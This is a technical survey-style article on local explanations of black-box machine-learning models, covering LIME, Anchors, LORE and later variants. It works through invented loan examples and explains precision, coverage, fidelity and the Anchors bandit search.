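# Local rule-based explanations of black-box models, and whether their rules hold for other inputs

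## Local surrogates, rules and the measures used to judge them

A local rule-based explanation is a short if-then statement that accounts for one output of a machine-learning model. For example, if a bank's model refuses a loan, the explanation might be "if the applicant is 25 or younger, has no job and wants more than 5,000, then refuse." When nobody can read a model directly, researchers compute such rules by sending it many altered versions of the same application and recording its outputs. This work is part of explainable artificial intelligence, the study of how to make the outputs of complex models understandable to people. The idea of a rule that "anchors" a prediction appeared in 2016, and two methods for computing local rules, Anchors and LORE, followed in 2018.

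The loan example comes from *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018), which introduced LORE. They use "black box" to mean a model that anyone can query for outputs but whose inner workings are unknown or too complex to read. This includes neural networks, old software and hand-coded expert systems. They assume that the analyst can query the model as often as necessary, which seems fair for a court case or for a manufacturer stress-testing its own component, but less so for an outsider who pays for each query.

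People usually want reasons for one decision. Burkart and Huber (2020), in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, remark that an applicant whose loan is approved will probably never ask for a detailed explanation, while a rejected one would find the reasons helpful. Local explanations may also be easier to produce, because a large model can lack an accurate short description and still behave simply around any one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, call this "zooming in". Guidotti and colleagues base LORE on the same expectation, which can turn out to be wrong: the boundary between the black box's outputs may be complicated overall, but close to one data point it has a good chance of being simple.

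*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) separates global explanations, which should be valid for any input, from local ones, which give the reasons for a single decision. A rule has features of both. The analyst computes it for one instance (the single input whose prediction needs explaining), but it applies to any input that meets its conditions, and a reader will naturally use it for other inputs.

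### The surrogate recipe

A local surrogate is a simple model that imitates the black box near one instance. To build one, the analyst makes altered copies of the instance, records the black box's output for each, and fits a simple model to these pairs, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The analyst then reads the explanation from the simple model. Because the fit uses the black box's outputs instead of the true labels, the surrogate is fitted to the black box's errors too.

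The linear method with which later papers compare their rules is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced. "Model-agnostic" means that the method uses only inputs and outputs and so works on any black box. The explanation of an instance $x$ is

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\ \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

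Here $f$ is the black box, and $f(x)$ is the probability it assigns to the class in question. $G$ is a family of simple models, and $g$ is one of them. The proximity $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as $z$, an altered copy of $x$, gets farther from $x$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ reproduces $f$, giving more weight to errors near $x$. $\Omega(g)$ penalizes complexity, such as the depth of a decision tree or the number of non-zero weights in a linear model. The formula selects the $g$ that minimizes the sum of the loss and the penalty.

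For linear surrogates the loss is a weighted squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z,z'}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big)$$

Here $z'$ is a simplified description of $z$. For a text, it is a string of ones and zeros marking which words remain. $D$ is a distance, and the kernel width $\sigma$ sets how fast a copy's weight falls with distance. A copy at distance $\sigma$ gets a weight of about 0.37, and one at $2\sigma$ about 0.02. The penalty is zero for up to $K$ non-zero feature weights and infinite for more. Finding the exact minimum is intractable, so LIME selects $K$ features with the lasso (a regression that pushes most weights to zero) and then fits their weights by least squares. With 5,000 altered copies, explaining one output of a 1,000-tree random forest took under three seconds on a laptop.

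A single explanation can reveal that an accurate classifier relies on words unrelated to its task. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish newsgroup posts about atheism from those about Christianity, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, LIME assigned weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples belonged to the atheism class.

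The analyst fits the surrogate to the altered copies, which are called the neighbourhood. The probability distribution that produces them is called the perturbation distribution. Both can be chosen in different ways. For text, LIME deletes words at random. For tables, according to the chapter *LIME* in Christoph Molnar's online textbook, the software draws each feature separately from a normal distribution centred on the training data, so only the proximity weights make the result local. The default kernel width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. Molnar can find no justification for this figure, and he shows a case where changing the width reverses the sign of a feature's effect. He regards the choice of neighbourhood as the biggest problem with LIME on tabular data.

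### Rules and their scores

A rule is a conjunction of conditions on features followed by an output. Its advantage over a set of linear weights is that anyone can check whether it applies to an input. In *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) call explanations that mark out a region in this way "explicitly scoped", and contrast them with local linear models, which often don't state the region where they are valid.

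Take an invented lender and the rule "if income is over 50 and debt is at most 50, then approve", in thousands. The instance is an applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 30, whom the black box approves. Precision is the share of inputs satisfying the rule to which the black box gives the rule's output. Coverage is the share of all inputs that satisfy the rule. In the notation of the Anchors paper, with $A(z)=1$ when input $z$ satisfies rule $A$ and $D$ now standing for the perturbation distribution,

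$$\mathrm{prec}(A)=\mathbb{E}_{D(z|A)}\big[\mathbf{1}_{f(x)=f(z)}\big],\qquad \mathrm{cov}(A)=\mathbb{E}_{D(z)}\big[A(z)\big]$$

where $D(z|A)$ means draws from $D$ that satisfy the rule. An anchor is a rule that the instance satisfies and whose precision reaches a set threshold $\tau$, which Ribeiro and colleagues put at 0.95. The definitions have lasted: *MAnchors* (2025) repeats them, again relative to a distribution of altered inputs near $x$.

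Fidelity is the agreement between a surrogate's outputs and the black box's on a stated set of inputs. Measuring it requires a surrogate that gives an output for every input, so the lender's surrogate here is the rule plus "otherwise refuse".

| | 200 synthetic neighbours | 1,000 real applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfy the rule | 80 | 150 |
| Satisfy it, and the black box approves | 76 | 120 |
| Do not satisfy it, and the black box refuses | 90 | 765 |
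| Precision | 76/80 = 95% | 120/150 = 80% |
| Coverage | 80/200 = 40% | 150/1,000 = 15% |
| Fidelity | 166/200 = 83% | 885/1,000 = 88.5% |

The rule and the black box are the same in both columns. In this example, the black box refuses anyone whose income exceeds their debt by 10 or less. The rule therefore goes wrong in one corner, where income is between 50 and 60 and debt is between 40 and 50. Few synthetic neighbours fall in that corner, because the sampler varied income and debt independently, but many real applicants do, so precision is lower on real applicants. Fidelity is higher, because most real applicants fail the rule's conditions and "otherwise refuse" is usually right about them.

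Papers compute measures with the same name on different inputs. The Anchors algorithm estimates precision on perturbed inputs during its search, but the experiments in the same paper report precision on a test set. Guidotti and colleagues compute a rule's precision on the synthetic neighbourhood but its coverage on the real instances to be explained. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) treats every point of the feature space as possible and assumes no distribution. Guidotti and colleagues and Bodria and colleagues both define fidelity on the instances used to train the surrogate, so a deep enough decision tree can score close to 100% by memorising them.

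None of these measures refers to the truth. A rule can have perfect precision for a model that is always wrong.

### Testing a rule on the black box, or reading it off a surrogate

Anchors works on the black box directly. It holds fixed the features that a candidate rule mentions, varies the others, and counts how often the output stays the same. For the review "This movie is not bad", which a sentiment model labels positive, a candidate rule might be that the words "not" and "bad" are both present. The algorithm swaps the remaining words for similar ones and queries the model again. The resulting anchor is a sufficient condition for the output, up to the chosen threshold. When either word is missing, the anchor gives no information about the output. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) had already proposed this approach in *Nothing Else Matters*, under the name aLIME. In their example, a salary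 model almost always predicts 50,000 dollars or less for people with no education beyond high school.

LORE first generates a synthetic neighbourhood around the instance and trains a decision tree on the black box's outputs there. The tree serves as a surrogate, and the conditions along the instance's path from root to leaf become the rule. The rule is true of the tree by construction, but it may not hold for the black box, which the tree only approximates. Guidotti and colleagues found that the tree and the black box agreed on the instance itself 96.2% of the time, averaged over their datasets and types of black box. In the remaining cases, the rule explains an output that the black box did not give for that instance.

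A surrogate tree also yields counterfactual rules, which state the changed conditions that would give a different output, because it describes the part of the neighbourhood with the opposite outcome. In the paper's example, a 22-year-old without a job or a car wants a loan of 10,000. The tree would grant the loan to someone over 25 who asks for no more than 5,000, or to someone with a clerk's job and a car. Anchors don't include counterfactual rules. The fact that a rule comes from a tree doesn't settle its quality, since an analyst can sample inputs that satisfy the rule and measure its precision on the black box, as for any anchor.

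### What "the rule generalises" can mean

A rule transfers when the black box also gives the rule's output for inputs that satisfy the rule but were not used to build it. The source of these new inputs affects how informative this result is.

They may be fresh samples from the same neighbourhood. Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020), in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, give the standard measure, neighbourhood fidelity:

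$$\mathrm{NF}(f,g)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim N_x}\big[(f(x')-g_x(x'))^2\big]\Big]$$

In their notation, $D$ is the distribution of real data, $N_x$ is the neighbourhood distribution around $x$, and $g_x$ is the surrogate for $x$. Despite its name, the quantity is an error, so lower values are better. A rule that scores well on its own samples but badly on new ones has fitted noise, which more queries will often fix. An anchor's statistical guarantee addresses this problem, because it covers further draws from the perturbation distribution.

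Real inputs from the data distribution set a harder test, and more queries do not help with it. Features in real data depend on one another, so real inputs fill only a thin part of the space, and models can behave erratically outside it. Li and colleagues argue that independent noise on each feature puts many neighbours in regions irrelevant to the task, and that the surrogate then spends its limited capacity on the black box's behaviour there. Their alternative, mirrored neighbourhood fidelity, swaps the roles:

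$$\mathrm{MNF}(f,g)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim N_x^{\mathrm{mir}}}\big[(f(x)-g_{x'}(x))^2\big]\Big]$$

The point to predict, $x$, is a real input, and the surrogate comes from a nearby point $x'$. A loan officer does something similar when they apply one applicant's explanation to the next applicant.

For tables, Anchors narrows the gap between generated samples and real inputs by sampling from real validation rows, but does not close it. The algorithm fixes the features in the rule and takes all the others from another row, so it can combine an income of 55 with the age, job and savings of somebody who earns 20. For images, it superimposes a different picture on everything outside the anchor, and Ribeiro and colleagues describe the resulting distribution as "quite unrealistic". Only their precision figures on held-out rows measure how well the rules hold for real inputs.

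The mix of real inputs can also change after the analyst has measured a rule. Dasgupta and colleagues define the "sufficiency" of an explanation as the probability that another input to which it applies gets the same output, with inputs drawn as they arise in practice. For an anchor, this is its precision under that distribution. Faithfulness may therefore need reassessing in each new setting. For example, they suggest that explanations of an animal recogniser might reasonably ignore marsupials in North America but not in Australia. Suppose a recession moves the invented lender's applicants towards the bad corner, so that 75 of the next 150 who satisfy the rule fall into it. The rule's precision drops to 50% even though the model has not changed. The model's accuracy may or may not fall too, and checking it would not reveal that the rule had failed.

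Only a rule with no exceptions avoids this dependence, because its precision is 100% under every distribution. Anchors are informally described as rules under which changes to the other features do not matter, and *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) argues that a formal proof should confirm this if it is true. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) reports such a check on boosted-tree models with 50 trees per class. It found counterexamples to more than 99% of the anchors for the *recidivism* and *german* datasets, and to more than 80% for *adult* and *compas*. These rates make anchors look worse than they are, because a 95% threshold allows exceptions, while a single counterexample anywhere in the feature space fails a rule, even if no applicant has that combination of values. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* still judges explanations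 of this type unlikely to make a model trustworthy, even after allowing for inferred background knowledge. The counterexamples show that an anchor cannot be assumed to hold for every input that meets its conditions.

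## Deciding whether a linear surrogate is good enough

Finding a rule requires a search, and the rule may have exceptions, so the analyst should first check whether a linear surrogate is good enough. A linear surrogate is quick to fit and gives each feature a single weight. It can have low fidelity because the analyst fitted it to the wrong points, or because no linear model can match the black box's behavior, even close to the instance. Better samples can fix the first problem, but the second requires a different kind of surrogate.

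### A lender that no straight line can imitate

Take a second invented lender, again with amounts in thousands. Its model approves a loan if exactly one of two conditions holds, income over 50 or debt over 50, but it always refuses when debt is under 10. The instance is an applicant with an income of 55 and a debt of 45, whom the model approves. The analyst samples both features uniformly within 10 either way, so income runs from 45 to 65 and debt from 35 to 55. The samples divide as follows:

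| | Debt at most 50 | Debt over 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Income over 50 | approve, 56.25% | refuse, 18.75% |
| Income at most 50 | refuse, 18.75% | approve, 6.25% |

The linear cut "approve if debt is at most 50" matches the model only in the top row, for a total of 75% of samples. No straight line does better, but "approve if income is over 50" and "approve if income exceeds debt by more than 10" do equally well. The first cut puts all the weight on debt, the second puts it all on income, and the third splits it equally, so the analyst can't use fidelity to choose between them. An ordinary least-squares fit also splits the weight equally, and it accounts for less than a quarter of the variance in the model's outputs. For comparison, a surrogate that approved everyone would agree with the model on 62.5% of samples.

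The rule "if income is over 50 and debt is at most 50, then approve" covers the top-left cell, so its precision is 100% and its coverage is 56%. With "otherwise refuse" added, it agrees with the model on 94% of samples. The model also refuses debts under 10, but this doesn't affect these figures because no sample has a debt that low. A later section tests the rule there.

Shrinking the neighbourhood would hide the problem. The model approves every sample within 5 of the input in either direction, so "approve everyone" has perfect fidelity there but gives no information about income or debt. A fidelity figure therefore means little until the analyst compares it with the share of samples that receive the most common output.

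### When the neighbourhood is at fault

In *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) argue that LIME samples so widely that globally important features hide locally important ones, even though it gives nearby samples more weight. They compare this to a decision tree, where a feature near the root influences most inputs and one near the leaves matters only in a small region, so a widely spread sample mostly reflects the features near the root.

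They tested this on half-moons, a synthetic dataset of 1,000 points with two features, in which the two classes form interlocking crescents. The black box was a random forest. They ran LIME on three points where the boundary between the classes runs in different directions. LIME's three lines still had similar slopes, close to the trend of the whole dataset, and for one point the slope had the wrong sign.

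Laugel and colleagues measured this effect by scoring each surrogate on points drawn uniformly from a ball around the instance. LIME's surrogates matched the black box less closely in small balls than in large ones. An analyst can use the same test as a quick check, since a surrogate that gets more accurate as the ball grows has fit the black box's global shape.

Their own method, called LS for "local surrogate", changes only the sample. It searches outwards from the instance in growing spheres until the black box's output changes, then draws points uniformly from a ball around the place where that happened. This gives the fit examples of both outputs. The surrogate is still linear. They compared LS with LIME at its default kernel width and with a version whose width they had optimised for each dataset. The scores are average local fidelity, where 1 is perfect:

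| Dataset | LIME, default width | LIME, optimised width | LS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| News | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Optimising the width solved most of the problem on half-moons but did little elsewhere, so an analyst can't count on fixing a poor fit by adjusting the width alone. On cancer and tennis, a line was adequate once the sample was in the right place. The lower scores on credit and news may mean that no line fits the boundary there, but the experiment can't confirm this. All of these scores come from generated points. The paper also gives the ball's radius as 0.05 in one place and 0.2 in another (as a fraction of the distance from the instance to the farthest data point).

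Moving the sample to the boundary creates another problem, because the surrogate can miss a relevant feature. In the loan example, the nearest refusals lie 5 away in two directions, one across the income limit and the other across the debt limit. A small ball around either crossing contains only one of the limits, so a line would fit it perfectly but mention only income or only debt, depending on which crossing the search found.

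A tree surrogate can fit better than a linear one even where a line would separate the classes. *FAT Forensics* (2019), which describes a software toolbox, gives an example on two-crescent data. Near the chosen point, an almost vertical line would separate the classes, but the fitted linear surrogate is tilted because of how the data are distributed. A tree surrogate follows the boundary better, but so would a line fitted to better samples. *bLIMEy* (2019) makes a similar comparison and concludes that trees are superior for complex boundaries. Each comparison relies on pictures of one chosen point, without fidelity scores.

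The right size of neighbourhood also varies between instances. In *MASALA*, Anwar, Griffiths and colleagues (2024) illustrate how a line fitted to too large a region misses the local shape, while one fitted to too small a region follows accidental irregularities. Their method therefore divides each feature's values separately into ranges where the black box's predictions follow a linear trend, rather than using a fixed width. It then fits a linear regression to the training points that fall in the same range as the instance on every feature. They report more faithful explanations than LIME's on two regression tasks, predicting the remaining life of turbofan engines and the air temperature at Heathrow.

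One reason for caution about MASALA is that it assumes a linear region surrounds each instance and looks for these regions one feature at a time, which can miss an interaction. If incomes and debts were spread evenly from 0 to 100, the invented lender would approve 40% of applicants with incomes over 50 and 50% of the rest, so income alone would seem to make little difference. Another reason is its narrow fidelity measure. Anwar and colleagues distrust scores on unrealistic perturbations, so they use only the surrogate's error on the instance itself, averaged over 20 instances. A surrogate that always returned the black box's output for that instance, whatever the input, would score perfectly.

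### When the surrogate is too simple

One can measure how much error comes from each cause by changing the sample while keeping the linear surrogate, then changing the surrogate while keeping the sample. In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2026) compare three methods that allow this. Their December 2025 preprint of the same title describes the same method and experiments, so the two versions count as one piece of evidence.

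The new method HF-LIME (for "high-fidelity") builds on LIME and uses the sampling of the earlier LEMON. LEMON draws a random direction from the instance and then a distance that follows LIME's kernel, so its samples are local from the start and need no weights. LEMON still fits a linear surrogate, which HF-LIME replaces with multivariate adaptive regression splines. These are sums of hinge functions such as $\max(0, x-t)$, which is flat up to $t$ and then rises. A sum of hinges can change slope wherever the black box does, and products of hinges can represent interactions.

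The experiments used five tabular datasets (wine, diabetes, breast cancer, credit and liver patients) with 9 to 32 features. There were three black boxes, namely naive Bayes, a random forest and a neural network, and six kernel widths. The error is the root mean square error (RMSE) between the surrogate's probabilities and the black box's, on 50,000 synthetic points per instance. On average, LEMON's error was 47% lower than LIME's, and HF-LIME's was a further 32% below LEMON's. Both causes therefore matter, but their shares differ greatly between cases:

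| Case | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, naive Bayes, default width | 0.513 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Wine, random forest, default width | 0.376 | 0.124 | 0.065 |
| Diabetes, naive Bayes, width 0.1 | 0.018 | 0.016 | 0.002 |

For breast cancer, all of the error came from the sampling. For diabetes at the narrow width, nearly all of the improvement came from using a nonlinear surrogate rather than from new samples. Shrestha and colleagues' claim that HF-LIME is consistently the most accurate is nearly true. LEMON had the lower error in only 2 of the 90 combinations.

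The comparison with LIME is less reliable than the one between LEMON and HF-LIME because the test points follow the distribution that LEMON and HF-LIME were trained on. Shrestha and colleagues designed that distribution to match LIME's weighting, but LIME fitted its line to points drawn in another way. In several cases LIME's error exceeded 0.5, which is worse than answering 0.5 every time. The error of 0.001 may also be misleading, because a linear surrogate can come that close to a probability over a wide region only if the probability hardly changes there. The surrogate may just be giving nearly every input the same answer, like "approve everyone".

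None of this shows that rules should replace a linear surrogate. Shrestha and colleagues dismiss tree-based surrogates as less accurate, but their experiment doesn't include one. They also claim that splines are about as easy to interpret as a linear model. However, HF-LIME's last step adds up the contributions of all hinges that involve the same feature, so a reader who sees only these totals can't tell where the surrogate bends. The measured fidelity therefore describes the splines, not the explanation the reader receives.

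### When the line is exact and the rule is tiny

Suppose a model has ten features, each uniform between 0 and 1, and outputs "yes" when they sum to more than 5. The linear surrogate "yes if the sum is over 5" matches the model on every input.

A rule can only set limits on single features. For a "yes", upper limits do not help, so the best rule requires each feature $x_i$ to exceed some value $a_i$. For full precision, even the worst input that satisfies the rule must be a "yes", which means that the limits themselves must sum to at least 5. The coverage is the product of the remaining ranges:

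$$\mathrm{cov}=\prod_{i=1}^{10}(1-a_i)\quad\text{with}\quad\sum_{i=1}^{10}a_i\ge 5$$

The factors sum to at most 5, and for a fixed sum a product is largest when its factors are equal. Coverage is therefore highest when each $a_i$ is 0.5. The rule then covers $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.1%, of inputs, even though the model outputs "yes" for half of all inputs. For many instances the coverage is even lower, because the rule must also hold for the instance, and a single feature below 0.5 forces the other limits up.

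Allowing exceptions helps, but not enough. If every feature only has to exceed 0.23, coverage rises to about 7% with a precision of about 95%, but the rule still has ten conditions.

Anchors and LORE both face this difficulty because, as Mullins (2023) observes in *The Shape of Explanations*, their rules mark out rectangles. Mullins proves that such rules can explain a linear classifier at every point except those on the boundary. The theorem does not guarantee any minimum coverage, and Mullins lists such a guarantee as an open problem. In practice, according to *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)* (2023), existing rule-based explainers return overcomplicated and unintuitive rules where the boundary is a slanted line.

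### Judging a line by its precision

Defenders of linear explanations can also question the yardstick. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, distinguish two errors that an explanation can make. They first turn every feature into yes-or-no conditions, coded as $+1$ and $-1$. An explanation is then a list of weights $w$, at most $k$ of them non-zero, whose weighted sum equals the black box's output for the instance: $w\cdot x=f(x)$. With the loss $\ell(y,y')=\tfrac14(y-y')^2$, the errors are

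$$R(w)=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(z),f(x))\ \big|\ w\cdot z=w\cdot x\big],\qquad F(w)=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(w\cdot z,f(z))\big]$$

The relevance error $R$ measures how much the black box's output differs between the instance and other inputs with the same weighted sum. For a rule, $R$ is one minus the precision. The fidelity error $F$ covers every input in the neighbourhood.

The two errors differ in the loan example. Approval is coded as $+1$ and refusal as $-1$, and the linear explanation gives "income over 50" a weight of ½ and "debt over 50" a weight of −½. Only the applicants in the top-left cell of the earlier table, including the instance, score 1. The model approves all of them, so the relevance error is zero. The fidelity error is 0.16, because the scores in the other three cells are wrong. If the linear explanation is read as covering only the applicants who score 1, it is equivalent to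 the rule "income over 50 and debt at most 50". Koriche and colleagues prove more generally that sparse linear explanations include such rules as a special case.

Weights can also show that two conditions have opposite effects on a prediction, which a list of conditions cannot. In one example, a bank charges a customer 8% interest. A low debt ratio takes 3 points off the rate and a short credit history adds 11. A rule would only name the two conditions.

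The relevance error is extremely hard to compute, so their method minimises the fidelity error in its place. This is safe in one direction. Suppose the perturbation distribution changes each feature independently, and let $\kappa$ be its concentration, so that a larger $\kappa$ keeps samples closer to the instance. Then

$$R(w)\le(1+e^{-\kappa})^k\,F(w)$$

Inputs that share the instance's score contribute $R(w)$ times their probability to $F(w)$, and the other inputs cannot contribute a negative amount, so $R(w)$ is at most $F(w)$ divided by that probability. The inputs that share the score include all those that agree with the instance on the $k$ weighted features, and each feature keeps its value with probability $1/(1+e^{-\kappa})$. With five weighted features, $R(w)$ is therefore at most about $4.8\,F(w)$ at $\kappa=1$ and $1.3\,F(w)$ at $\kappa=3$. In the loan example, the factor is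 16/9, which is one divided by the rule's coverage.

A faithful linear explanation is therefore also relevant, within that factor, but a relevant one may not be faithful. The loan weights have no relevance error but a substantial fidelity error, and a search that minimises fidelity error can miss such explanations. Low fidelity alone is enough to reject a linear explanation if the reader uses the weights to predict what would happen if income or debt changed, but not if the reader only wants to know who else gets the same output.

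In the experiments, Koriche and colleagues' explanations had consistently lower relevance error than LIME's. LIME sometimes had lower fidelity error, which they attribute to its not having to match the black box's output on the instance itself. They compared their method only with other linear explainers and left Anchors out, so the results do not show that linear explanations do better than rules. The conversion to yes-or-no conditions is also a drawback, because the ten-feature model is linear in the original values but not in conditions such as "feature 3 is over 0.5".

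### Testing the boundary in advance

APE (adapted post-hoc explanations), introduced in *When Should We Use Linear Explanations?* by Delaunay, Galárraga and Largouët (2022), automates the choice between a linear and a rule-based explanation. It finds the closest input to the instance with a different output, then samples a region around that input large enough to include the instance. It tests whether the samples of each class form a single cluster and whether each sample's nearest neighbour belongs to the same class as the sample. If both tests succeed, APE returns a linear surrogate. Otherwise it returns an anchor or a shallow tree, along with one counterfactual example for each cluster of inputs with the other output.

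The clusters matter because linear surrogates fitted to different parts of the boundary can have contradictory weights. For one point in the half-moons data, APE found three clusters of opposite-class inputs. Linear surrogates fitted near two of them gave the first feature weights of 0.79 and −0.53.

Experiments with APE covered twelve tabular datasets and five kinds of black box, with 100 instances for each combination of the two. On held-out synthetic points, linear surrogates were on average 0.124 more accurate for instances where the tests had favoured a line than for those where they had rejected one. On text, the difference was never more than 0.05, and it was reversed in 2 of 12 cases. The need for rules depended mainly on the dataset. The tests rejected a line for at least 99% of instances in a blood-donation dataset and for at most 16% in one about Titanic passengers. The need also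 depended on the black box, since for the *adult* income data the tests rejected a line for 25% of instances with a voting ensemble and 65% with gradient boosting.

The tests reject too many linear surrogates. For a neural network trained on mortality data, they rejected a linear surrogate for every instance, even though the surrogate's accuracy was 1.000. The neighbour test is probably part of the reason, because it requires every sample's nearest neighbour to belong to the same class. In a dense sample, some points just beside the boundary have their nearest neighbour on the other side, even if the boundary is straight. The ten-feature model would almost certainly fail this test. Fitting a linear surrogate and measuring its error takes little more computation than these tests, and it shows directly whether the surrogate is good enough.

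### A procedure

The analyst should decide beforehand how much disagreement between the surrogate and the black box to tolerate, since this depends on what the explanation is for. The remaining steps need only queries to the black box.

1. Sample around the instance and count how often each output occurs. If nearly all the outputs are the same, widen the neighbourhood, or find the nearest input with a different output and sample around that, keeping the instance inside the region.
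2. Fit the linear surrogate to part of the sample and measure its fidelity on the rest. Compare the result with the share of the commonest output. If the black box returns probabilities, compare the surrogate's error with that of a constant equal to their average.
3. Repeat this at several widths, even if the first result was good. If fidelity improves as the neighbourhood grows, or a weight changes sign, suspect the sampling. Keep the surrogate linear, and draw local samples directly instead of reweighting distant ones.
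4. If the line still falls short, keep the same samples and fit a shallow decision tree or a spline. A large improvement means that the line was too simple. If a tree achieves it, look for a rule. If only the spline does, the boundary probably slants or curves, and a rule would need many conditions.
5. Measure the rule's precision and coverage on fresh samples, and count its conditions. A rule with two conditions that covers half the neighbourhood is worth having. If it needs ten conditions to cover 0.1%, go back to the line or use the spline, and report the error with it.
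6. If a line and a rule both pass, choose by the reader's question. Someone who wants to know which other applicants would get the same answer needs the rule, while someone who wants to know how much each feature contributed needs the weights.

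## Finding a sufficient rule with Anchors

Anchors, a method Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2018, searches for a rule that is sufficient for the black box's output. The analyst supplies the instance, a way to generate altered copies of it, and the precision the rule must reach.

### What the search tries to find

For an arbitrary black box, nobody can compute a rule's precision exactly. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore estimate it from samples and require the rule to pass the threshold $\tau$ with high probability:

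$$P\big(\mathrm{prec}(A)\ge\tau\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

A rule's true precision is fixed, so the probability here refers to the random sampling used to estimate it. With $\delta$ at 0.05, the search should wrongly accept a rule below the threshold no more than about one time in 20.

Many rules can pass. The rule that lists every feature value of the instance always does, but it applies to almost nothing else. The search should therefore return the passing rule with the largest coverage:

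$$\max_{A}\ \mathrm{cov}(A)\quad\text{subject to}\quad P\big(\mathrm{prec}(A)\ge\tau\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

Checking every rule is out of the question. With one possible condition for each of 20 features, there are already more than a million.

Precision is how often the output "stays the same", and the analyst can choose which property of the output this refers to. The method can therefore explain models that don't return a class. For a model that translates English into Portuguese, Ribeiro and colleagues asked when the translation would contain "Esta", a feminine form of "this". The anchor was the presence of "This", "is" and "question" in the English sentence.

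### How the search works

The search starts with the empty rule, which every input satisfies. It generates candidate rules, each adding one condition that is true of the instance, and keeps the most precise one. It then extends that rule in the same way, repeating until a rule passes the threshold.

The algorithm has to find the most precise candidate rule with few queries. Using the same number of samples for every candidate would spend too many on clearly imprecise rules and too few on telling apart rules of similar precision. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler tries to find the slot machine with the best payout rate in as few pulls as possible. Each candidate rule is a machine, and pulling it means generating an altered input that satisfies the rule and querying the black box. The reward is 1 if the output matches the instance's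 output and 0 otherwise.

An algorithm called KL-LUCB, which Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan published in 2013, decides which machine to pull. It keeps a confidence interval for each candidate's precision. If a share $\hat p$ of $n$ samples has matched so far, the interval contains every value $q$ for which

$$n\left[\hat p\,\ln\frac{\hat p}{q}+(1-\hat p)\ln\frac{1-\hat p}{1-q}\right]\le\beta$$

The expression in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (the "KL" in the name), which grows as $q$ fits the observed share less well. The limit $\beta$ rises as $\delta$ shrinks, so requiring higher confidence widens the intervals.

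At each step, the algorithm takes one more sample for the candidate with the highest estimated precision and one for whichever other candidate has the highest upper bound. It stops when that upper bound exceeds the first candidate's lower bound by no more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the first candidate's precision is then within $\varepsilon$ of the best candidate's.

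The best candidate in a round may not be an anchor, so the algorithm also compares the confidence interval for the rule's precision with $\tau$. The rule passes if the whole interval lies above $\tau$ and fails if the whole interval lies below it. If the interval contains $\tau$, the algorithm keeps sampling until it no longer does.

A search that keeps only one rule per round can't undo a bad choice. Suppose owning a home had a precision of 80% on its own, while income and debt had 75% each but 100% together. The search would start with home ownership and end up with three conditions where two are enough. In all their experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues therefore use a beam search, which keeps the $B$ best candidates after each round and extends all of them. Whenever a candidate passes the precision threshold, it becomes the best anchor if it has more coverage than the previous best. The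 algorithm drops any candidate that covers no more than the best anchor, because further conditions can't increase coverage. When no candidates remain, it returns the best anchor. The statistical guarantee applies only to precision. A wider beam makes it more likely that the returned rule has the largest possible coverage, but doesn't guarantee it.

The search is short for the second invented lender, whose model approves if exactly one of income and debt is over 50. The instance again has an income of 55 and a debt of 45, and the samples come from the same neighbourhood.

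| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Empty rule | 62.5% | 100% |
| Income over 50 | 75% | 75% |
| Debt at most 50 | 75% | 75% |
| Income over 50 and debt at most 50 | 100% | 56% |

In the first round, the two single conditions are equally precise, so their confidence intervals would never separate. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ lets a search that keeps one rule pick either, while a beam of 10 keeps both. Neither condition passes $\tau=0.95$ alone. In the second round, the rule combining them matches the model's original prediction on every sample and passes. No other candidate can have more coverage, so the search ends.

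The number of queries needed follows from the formula for the interval. With $\beta=\ln(1/\delta)$, the smallest reasonable value, about 14 samples are enough to reject a rule with 75% precision, and 59 matches in a row are enough to accept the pair. A rule with 96% precision, one point above the threshold, would need about 2,700 samples. Real searches need more, because $\beta$ must be larger to account for comparing many candidates many times. Most queries therefore go to rules close to the threshold, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest capping the number of samples for these rules.

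### The settings

Ribeiro and colleagues chose parameter values that seemed reasonable and left an analysis of their effect to future work. The documentation of Alibi, an open-source library that includes a version of Anchors, describes what each parameter does.

| Setting | Published value | Effect of raising it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision threshold $\tau$ | 0.95 | More reliable rules, but longer, narrower and slower to find |
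| Error probability $\delta$ | 0.05 | Fewer samples, but more rules that pass by luck |
| Tolerance $\varepsilon$ | 0.1 | Rounds end sooner, but a worse candidate can win |
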